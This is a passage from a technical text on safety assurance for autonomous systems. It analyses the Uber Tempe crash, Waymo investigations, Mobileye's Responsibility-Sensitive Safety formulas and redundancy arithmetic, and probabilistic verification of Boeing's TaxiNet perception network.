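The software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from the person's measured velocity that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

On this description, the rule never applied to Herzberg, because the system never gave her that label. Yet the NTSB also writes that because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. If that is right, the map affected the classifier as well as the prediction, and the report doesn't explain how. The design clearly made no allowance for jaywalking.

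This was the easiest of the faults to find in advance, since Uber already knew about the hazard. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's limits for testing in Tempe covered speed, road type, weather and road surface, but the NTSB lists none about how pedestrians behave. A reviewer comparing the operating domain with the software would have asked how the car handles people who cross between junctions, and would have learned that Uber relied on the operator to deal with them.

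### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require more braking or jerk than the software was permitted to use. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits would prevent the collision, the software braked up to those limits. If the hazard remained but such braking would not prevent the collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

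Uber added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, which is dangerous in traffic. The NTSB accepts that a delay may be technically reasonable, but it objects to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

The rule also had a logical flaw that a reviewer could have found on paper. An emergency was a hazard that braking within the limits could not resolve. After another second at 44 mph, the car would be about 20 metres closer, so braking within the limits could work only if the hazard had eased in the meantime. If the hazard was real and stayed where it was, the software would never brake hard. A less urgent hazard could therefore get much harder braking than a more urgent one. Reviewers could have written a requirement that this never happen and checked the rule against it, much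 as the rolling-mill audit checked whether thicker slabs get larger reductions.

Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The delay itself may have mattered less than the limit on jerk. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. The first row below is the recorded result, and the others are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures:

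| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, Uber's limits at the time | 31 to 35 mph |
| No delay, jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Everything the tyres could give (0.92 g), instantly | Car stops about 1.5 m short |

No real brake works instantly, so no car could achieve the result in the last row. Still, the table suggests that removing the delay alone would have left a very dangerous collision. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but its tests then ran at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about a car at 45 mph.

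All of these faults were in rules that a person could read. The bad rules are much easier to pick out after a crash, and a reviewer in 2017 would have had many others to go through. But the questions that expose these faults are general, and a reviewer could have asked them without predicting this crash.

### The operator, the company and the factory brakes

The perception system and the rules acting on its classifications were only part of the cause. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against operator complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs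 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

In a safety case, "the operator watches the road" would be an assumption or a goal that needs evidence, and Uber had evidence against it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones. It checked the video infrequently and usually after a report, so many more operators may have broken the rule. Uber nevertheless cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash.

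The assumption also becomes weaker as the software improves. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting automation failures when failures are rare. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could respond to pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either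 avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's own system was in some respects worse than Volvo's factory system, which would brake to soften a crash. Switching off the factory system might have been defensible if Uber's had matched it. Somebody at Uber should have compared the two beforehand, but its group had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management.

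### Explaining the crash and assuring the next trip

The logs let investigators explain the crash unusually well. They could rule out a reported sensor failure and see which rule acted at each moment. The operator told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction with her for 19 minutes.

Some records, such as the video from the car, could have been misleading on their own. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but at the site, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

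The logs show when the label changed, and the NTSB fully explains how the readable rules used the labels. It doesn't explain why the classifier produced them.

A safety case needs different evidence because it has to support a claim about future trips. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had used the same software and none had hit a pedestrian, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that such collisions happen on fewer than one in about 17,000 trips. Very few of those trips can have included someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

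Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact.

That is encouraging, but it is one scene, and the developers already knew the answer. The new version also contained other changes, so we can't tell which of them helped. More importantly, the classifier got the label right this time. The replay therefore didn't test whether the new rules would work when the label keeps changing, as the 2018 rules did not.

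A developer could have made a stronger claim before the crash by writing a requirement for the rules that doesn't depend on the label: whatever the sequence of labels, the predicted paths must include one that continues the object's measured motion. Reviewers can check that in code, or even prove it. The remaining evidence would concern how accurately the lidar measures positions, which is much easier to test than whether a network recognises every pedestrian. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the next case, takes the idea of proved driving rules further, and the pedestrian-detector case sets numerical requirements for the detector itself.)

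### Recommendations, Uber's framework and UL 4600

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate these assessments. Submitting one was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB asked Arizona to make developers apply before testing and to have experts review the applications, and asked an association of state vehicle authorities to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

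Uber's group also published a safety case framework in 2019, written in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal was that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it were that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A framework sets out the goals and structure of the argument but not the evidence. Outsiders could see what Uber intended to argue, which was more than most developers had shown, but they couldn't judge whether the argument succeeded. Uber agreed to sell the group to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

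UL 4600, a standard first published in April 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, centres the evaluation of an autonomous vehicle on the developer's safety case, which an independent assessor reviews. The standard lists topics the case has to address but doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving performance, so the developer has to argue that the chosen criteria are good enough. It also calls for indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. For the Tempe vehicle, one could have been how often a tracked object's label changes.

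UL 4600 would not have covered the Tempe tests very well. Shortly before the standard was approved, the NTSB noted that it focused on production vehicles that drive without human supervision, and did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing. Uber's test programme depended on a supervising operator, so its safety case would have had to devote much more attention to her.

### Two Waymo investigations

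No driverless-car investigation from 2025 or 2026 has yet produced a public log that allows the same reconstruction. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list updated in April 2026, includes two open cases, both involving driverless Waymo cars. In Santa Monica, California, a car travelling at 17 mph hit a 9-year-old who had crossed quickly between stopped vehicles, and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary finding that the car braked, but not when it detected her, how it classified her or what paths it predicted, so readers can't tell whether it reacted as early as it could have.

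The second case, in Austin, Texas, allows a partial comparison. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. As in Tempe, the design relied on a person to make up for doubtful perception, and the person failed. The public record doesn't include how the car's software had classified the signals.

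By then Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from passing school buses, and it said the corrective software was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the deployment. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, estimates that the final report of the full investigation will take 12 to 24 months.

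## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: proved driving rules and redundant sensing

Several months before the Tempe crash, Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a driving rule with a proof. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the rule, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for safe distances and specifies what a car must do when a distance becomes unsafe. The car's planner may use machine learning to decide whether to overtake a truck, but RSS limits the acceleration it can command, much as the list of permitted reductions limited the rolling mill's controllers.

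The proof is sound but narrow, and it assumes that the car's estimate of the scene is correct. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a separate statistical argument based on redundant sensing subsystems, which depends on an assumption that is very hard to test.

### The minimum following distance

RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first rule is the easiest to write down.

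Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The formula needs these quantities:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b_min: the least that it brakes afterwards
- b_max: the hardest that the front car brakes

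During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car also travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car extra room. The minimum safe distance is therefore

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

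For an example with illustrative values, let both cars drive at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

- Response: 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m, after which the rear car is doing 31 m/s
- Braking: 31²/10 = 96.1 m
- Front car's stopping distance: 30²/16 = 56.25 m
- Minimum distance: 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 m

At 30 m/s, this is a gap of about 1.8 seconds.

### No crash that the car causes

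Under RSS, a gap below d_min is dangerous and requires a "proper response" from the rear car. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof works by induction. Every dangerous period begins when the gap is only just safe. By the definition of d_min, the proper response ends that period without a collision, so the next one also begins from a safe gap, and the same reasoning extends to the whole trip. In heavy traffic, the car can calculate its limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the method to lane changes, oncoming traffic, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs that the safety conditions are optimal, and compiles the verified model to Python for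 testing.

The proof shows that the car never causes a crash, which is weaker than showing that it never crashes. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car hits them but isn't responsible. A safety case with the goal "the car does not drive into a person" would also need evidence of how often pedestrians step out like this.

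EE Times summed up one early reaction as "are 'safety' and 'assigning faults' the same thing?" Mobileye replies in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that RSS never lets a car cause a collision just because it has the right of way, and lets it cross a solid line to avoid one. This is a fair answer to the charge that RSS is only about blame, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to the pedestrian at the red light.

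### Choosing the braking limits

The minimum distance depends heavily on the braking limits. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 55 m in the example becomes 66 m. If instead the rear car can be relied on to brake at 7 m/s² rather than 5, the 55 m becomes 28 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to assume the front car could stop instantly and stay 111 m back.

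The rear car can't determine how hard the front car is able to brake. If the front car can brake harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. Setting b_max very high avoids this, but the rear car then drives extremely cautiously, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap it leaves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice is a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. They also suggest different values for wet or icy roads. This is sensible, but the car then has to recognise ice, which is another perception problem.

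### When the car misjudges the gap

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that their driving policy assumes a sensing state that "faithfully represents the world around us". Suppose the rear car in the example overestimates distances by 10%. It measures a true gap of 50 m as 55 m and classifies the gap as safe. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as the rules require, the rear car still hits the front car at about 7 m/s (16 mph).

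Mobileye has reasonable answers for small errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a comfortable ride usually keeps the car well away from the minimum distance. Weast, writing for Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), adds that the formulas can include extra distance to cover known sensor errors. Weast also suggests using worst-case values that hold for any type of object, so that a changing label, as in Tempe, would do less harm. But RSS, like the office robot's stopping rule, can't respond to a car or a person that the sensors miss entirely.

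### Multiplying error rates

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous perception mistake. A "miss" is when the car takes a dangerous situation for a safe one. A "ghost" is the reverse, and may make the car brake hard in front of another. They want fewer than one such mistake in a billion hours of driving. For comparison, they put the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the US at one per million hours.

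Testing the complete system to this standard would take more than a billion hours, which "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" equates to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper proposes building three subsystems with different sensing technologies and taking a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake at once.

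Let p be the hourly rate of each kind of mistake in each subsystem. If the subsystems fail independently, a given pair makes the same kind of mistake in the same hour with probability p². There are three pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the combined rate is at most 6p². If p is one in 100,000, this bound is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target.

Each subsystem therefore needs about 100,000 hours of test data instead of a billion. About 330 drivers, each driving 300 hours a year, could record that in a year, and developers can replay the recordings after every software update. Showing the failure rates with 95% confidence would roughly triple both figures, which still leaves a 10,000-fold reduction. Multiplying the subsystems' hourly failure rates slightly overestimates how often they fail together, because two brief failures in the same hour needn't overlap.

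Mobileye later settled on two main subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. Weast's calculation for this design has a more modest goal, one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast estimates that 100 cars could collect the evidence in a few months. (Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver. With the paper's own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours, it is 2,000 times.)

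With only two subsystems, however, the multiplication can't reduce both kinds of mistake. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports danger, it misses a danger only when both fail, but either one can cause a ghost. Weast accepts the ghosts because unnecessary braking causes no crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but many drivers don't keep one.

### A small share of common failures

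Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between subsystems by assuming that two of them make the same mistake at most c times as often as independence would predict. This raises the bound to 6cp². With p at one in 100,000, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. They argue that c should be small but report no measurement of it.

Suppose that a share s of each subsystem's mistakes has a cause that affects all three at once. The combined rate is then roughly 2sp + 6p², and the shared part soon dominates:

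| Share of mistakes in common | Combined rate with p at 1 in 100,000 hours | Test hours per subsystem to meet the target | Saving compared with a billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.7 billion hours | 77,000 | 13,000 times |
| 0.01% | 1 in 380 million hours | 230,000 | 4,400 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 49 million hours | 2 million | 500 times |
| 1% | 1 in 5 million hours | 20 million | 50 times |
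| 10% | 1 in 500,000 hours | 200 million | 5 times |

If one mistake in a hundred is shared, the system misses its target by a factor of 200. To check from ordinary driving data that fewer than one miss in 10,000 is shared, testers would have to observe at least 10,000 misses by one subsystem. At one miss per 100,000 hours, that takes a billion hours, which is the amount of testing the argument was supposed to avoid.

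Dependent failures are less of a problem for Weast's more modest goal. If two subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours and share 1% of their failures, they fail together about once in a million hours. That rate is ten times worse than the goal but 20 times better than Weast's figure for human drivers. Redundancy can therefore support a claim of moderate improvement much more convincingly than a claim of one mistake in a billion hours.

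### Rain, glare and shared training data

Two subsystems' errors can be statistically dependent even if the subsystems have no fault in common. Suppose it rains 5% of the time and two subsystems, each with an overall error rate of p, make all their mistakes in the rain. Even if their mistakes are independent while it rains, they coincide at a rate of 20p², which is 20 times the rate for fully independent subsystems.

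Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address the objection that bad weather could make several sensors fail together. Radar works well in bad weather, though irrelevant metal objects can mislead it. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report ghosts because particles in the air reflect its pulses. Since the argument counts misses and ghosts separately, they think the sensors' errors are likely to be approximately independent. They add that a car whose lidar reports ghosts will drive slowly, which makes an unnecessary stop less dangerous.

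This is physically plausible, but it doesn't establish that c is below 1.7. Water droplets also weaken a sensor's signal, so a lidar may miss an object in the same downpour as a camera. Low sun, by contrast, mainly affects cameras, so a car with two subsystems has only radar and lidar to rely on while the glare lasts.

Subsystems that use different sensors can still make the same mistakes if they share training data. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 Mobileye presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, describes labelling data automatically and training smaller networks to imitate a large "teacher" network. If the camera and lidar networks both learn from labels that omit people lying on the road, both may miss such a person. A shared map is another possible source of common errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a 5 m error places a stopped car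 150 m away beside the road instead of in the lane. An outdated map could cause this mistake in every subsystem that uses it.

Another approach is to look for dependence between sensor errors and include it in the calculation. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They begin with an invented example in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. They calculate that, if the errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters, and that testing the whole car to the same standard would take 100 times as much data.

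They then drop the assumption. Engineers vary factors such as rain, speed and viewing angle on a test track, measure how each affects every sensor, and simulate the combined effect. They keep even a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors at once. They also include effects outside perception. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the car's stopping distance. Deliberately creating difficult conditions provides evidence about dependence that would take far too long to collect from ordinary driving. But the tests cover only the causes that someone thought to vary, so a gap in the training data could still go unnoticed.

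### Combining subsystems that disagree

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) reviewed safety reports from General Motors and Waymo and found little detail on how their cars resolve disagreements between duplicated channels. A majority vote works only for yes-or-no questions. If three subsystems each estimate the lane's position differently, there may be no majority, and that position affects which RSS rule applies.

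Mobileye later proposed a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each produce an answer, such as the course of the lane. The car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian finds it valid, and the Fallback's otherwise. Mobileye's *Driving AI* shows that for a yes-or-no question this reduces to a majority vote, so when the camera and the radar disagree about whether to brake, the car follows the lidar.

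The result can be wrong only in three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Guardian wrongly rejects the Primary, and the Fallback is wrong.
- The Guardian correctly rejects the Primary, but the Fallback is wrong too.

Each requires two failures. If every component fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the combined probability is at most about 3ε². Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use the example of one failure in 1,000 hours for ε, which makes the bound about one failure in 330,000 hours.

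The rule resolves disagreement well, and a reviewer can read it in full. But like the majority vote, it relies on the subsystems making errors independently. If the Primary and the Guardian misread an unusual road marking in the same way, the Guardian approves the wrong lane and the car never uses the Fallback.

### IEEE 2846 and use on the road

The idea of stating assumptions about other road users explicitly has spread well beyond Mobileye. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in safety models for automated driving. The braking limit b_max is one such assumption, so the standard can help a reviewer judge the inputs to a formula like d_min. A developer still needs separate evidence about perception.

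Weast chaired the working group for more than two years before Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over (IEEE, 2022). By May 2026, its eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but neither Mobileye nor Intel (IEEE, 2026). The group published IEEE 3321, which gives practical guidance on applying the standard, in April 2025, and an amendment covering more scenarios and road users in May 2026.

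Mobileye still uses RSS, but it has changed how it argues for the safety of the whole car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require the car to fail no more often than human drivers, which is much less strict than the 2017 standard of one mistake in a billion hours. They also require that unreasonable risks be eliminated. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that in January 2025 Shashua said developers should find and remove errors they can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to react to a baby lying on the road, and use redundancy for rare errors that nobody can predict. This is an improvement because testers can check every subsystem for an error they can reproduce.

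Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that tens of thousands of hours of validation data are enough, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early. The company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. These cars are good evidence that each subsystem can work without the other, but they don't show that the two fail at different times. The page gives no measured rate of joint failure.

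BMW's framework has supported the regulatory approval of its traffic-jam system, which allows the driver to look away from the road. MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility company, uses Mobileye's technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. Mobileye also plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

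## TaxiNet: replacing a neural network by its measured error rates

Mobileye's argument depends on sensing subsystems that almost never make a dangerous mistake. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, falls far short of that standard. It puts the aircraft's heading in the wrong range in about 30% of test images. Many of these mistakes are harmless, because another image soon follows and the controller can correct the aircraft's course. A safety case must establish how often the mistakes together cause the aircraft to leave the taxiway.

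*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability of failure without analysing the inside of the network. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates and joins the table to models of the controller and the aircraft. A program then computes the probability from the combined model. The method works for networks of any size. Its weak point is the assumption that future images will resemble those used to measure the error rates.

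### A network and nine rules

TaxiNet takes a 360 by 200 pixel colour image from a camera on the aircraft. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and heading relative to that line. Its average error is 1.2 m in distance and 7.9° in heading.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into five zones, each 3.2 m wide: far left, left, centre, right and far right. They divide headings into three ranges of about 23° each. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it. The controller in their model is a fixed policy with only nine entries, because it treats the far zones like the near ones:

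| Estimated zone | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right or far right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

A reviewer can check by hand that, if every estimate is correct, these rules bring the modelled aircraft back to the centre line from all 15 combinations of zone and heading. Any failure in the model therefore involves at least one incorrect estimate.

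### Turning images into probabilities

Boeing supplied 11,108 images together with the aircraft's true position and heading. TaxiNet's heading estimates for them were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight, TaxiNet classifies the heading as straight with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021. A similar table covers the five distance zones, where TaxiNet is correct for 62% of images.

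Developers call such a table a confusion matrix and usually produce one anyway. It replaces both the sensing function g and the perception function h. The model now draws the estimate ŝ at random, with probabilities that depend on the true state s, instead of computing it from an image.

The zones make the network look somewhat worse than it is. If the aircraft is 1.5 m to the right and TaxiNet reports 1.7 m, the reading counts as wrong because the border between zones is at 1.6 m. But the table also shows a real weakness in TaxiNet, which is much worse at recognising a right heading than a left one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. They also write that the network never confuses the left and right sides of the centre line, but their table includes eight images in which it does.

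### One step from the centre line

Suppose that the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. TaxiNet reads its zone as centre with probability 0.842, as right with probability 0.148 and as left with probability 0.010. The controller then goes straight in three cases:

- Centre, heading straight: 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568
- Right, heading left: 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.045
- Left, heading right: 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.0002

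The total probability is about 0.61. In the last two cases, two misreadings cancel out, so the controller still gives the right command. With the remaining probability, it turns the aircraft right (0.27) or left (0.12) when it should do neither.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in distance and heading are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. A larger table that counts pairs of readings would make the assumption unnecessary.

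### Three moves to the edge

The full model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In each cycle, the model draws a reading from the table, looks up the command and moves the aircraft. For example, a mistaken right turn takes a centred aircraft into the right zone and leaves it pointing right.

From the centre line, the aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The published tables give these probabilities for the route on the right (the right-hand column adds a run-time monitor):

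| Move | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and straight, but told to turn right | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| In the right zone, pointing right, but told to go straight | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| In the far right zone, pointing right, but told to go straight | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| All three in a row | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The same route on the left has a probability below 0.01%, because TaxiNet recognises left headings very accurately. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

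A longer run has too many routes to list by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the total probability of all routes to failure. For a horizon of 30, this takes less than 0.1 seconds. They plot the probabilities as curves without listing the values, but a later paper gives numbers for runs of 40 steps.

The aircraft model is very coarse because a single command can shift the aircraft by a whole zone and change its heading range. The 0.9% therefore describes the model and may not hold for a real aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer divisions and to validate the models in hardware simulations.

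### A monitor that reads the network's neurons

The run-time monitor is meant to reject images that TaxiNet is likely to misread. To build it, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the values of its neurons in three layers. A learning program then searched for rules about these values that held only when the network was off by more than 1 m or 5°. One rule, with eight conditions, applied to 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

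Of the 11,108 images in the main set, 82.1% pass the monitor. On those, heading accuracy is 76%, up from 70%, and distance accuracy is 66%, up from 62%. By the published counts, the monitor rejects 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong heading readings, along with 840 readings in the correct range. The monitor still more than halves the probability of the three-move route, because several small improvements multiply.

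If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. If the images were independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. But ten photographs taken from almost the same place in the same light will look nearly identical, so a monitor that rejects the first will probably reject the rest. The real system would therefore abort much more often than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the distance the aircraft would roll while the system took more images.

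### What the confidence intervals cover

The probabilities in the table are estimates because they come from a finite sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the tool FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. They could not get results within two hours for horizons beyond 4. In the published code, a horizon of 4 allows three moves, just enough for an aircraft on the centre line to leave the taxiway.

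To get even that far, they had to remove every transition that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images of an aircraft far to the left produced a reading on the right, so the model treats that error as impossible, although its true rate could be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence. In one small case, covering two moves, they could compute the intervals with and without those transitions, and the difference was very small. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the difference stays small over a long taxi route.

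A larger sample would narrow the intervals but would not help if the images came from the wrong conditions, because the analysis assumes that they are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A change in that distribution, such as when night falls or the aircraft uses a new airport, is called distribution shift.

### Bright and dark images

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 70% overall, but 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones.

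The kind of error also changes in the dark. For a centred aircraft pointing straight, TaxiNet was right in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and reported a left heading in 621. The controller responds to a left heading by turning right.

Some errors do no harm, however. When the aircraft was left of centre and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 765 dark images as "centred, heading left". The controller turns right in both states, so the command was still correct.

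Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light, this time with pairs of readings, and computed the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps:

| Light | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, so some of the 3.0% comes from starts that are off-centre or angled. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract. The contrast between bright and dark is much more credible, since both models use the same controller and aircraft.

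The single table treats the light as if someone switched it at random before every image. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of Boeing's images were bright. Weighting the bright and dark results accordingly gives about 33%, so the single table's 30.7% is a reasonable average over trips. But no individual trip has that risk. An operator who taxis only by day would be far safer than the average suggests, and one who taxis at night far less safe. The average also depends on how many dark images Boeing happened to collect, which need not match the airport. (Such a description of how often each condition occurs in use is called an operational profile, and the underwater-robot case covers it.)

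### Proofs for any order of conditions

Nobody can predict the sequence of light and dark on future trips, so Watson and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for every sequence. They look for a set of starting conditions with two properties: a 20-step stretch that starts in the set fails with probability at most ε, and a stretch that doesn't fail ends in the set. The solver Z3 checks both properties. If they hold for every type of stretch, the probability of failure over k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

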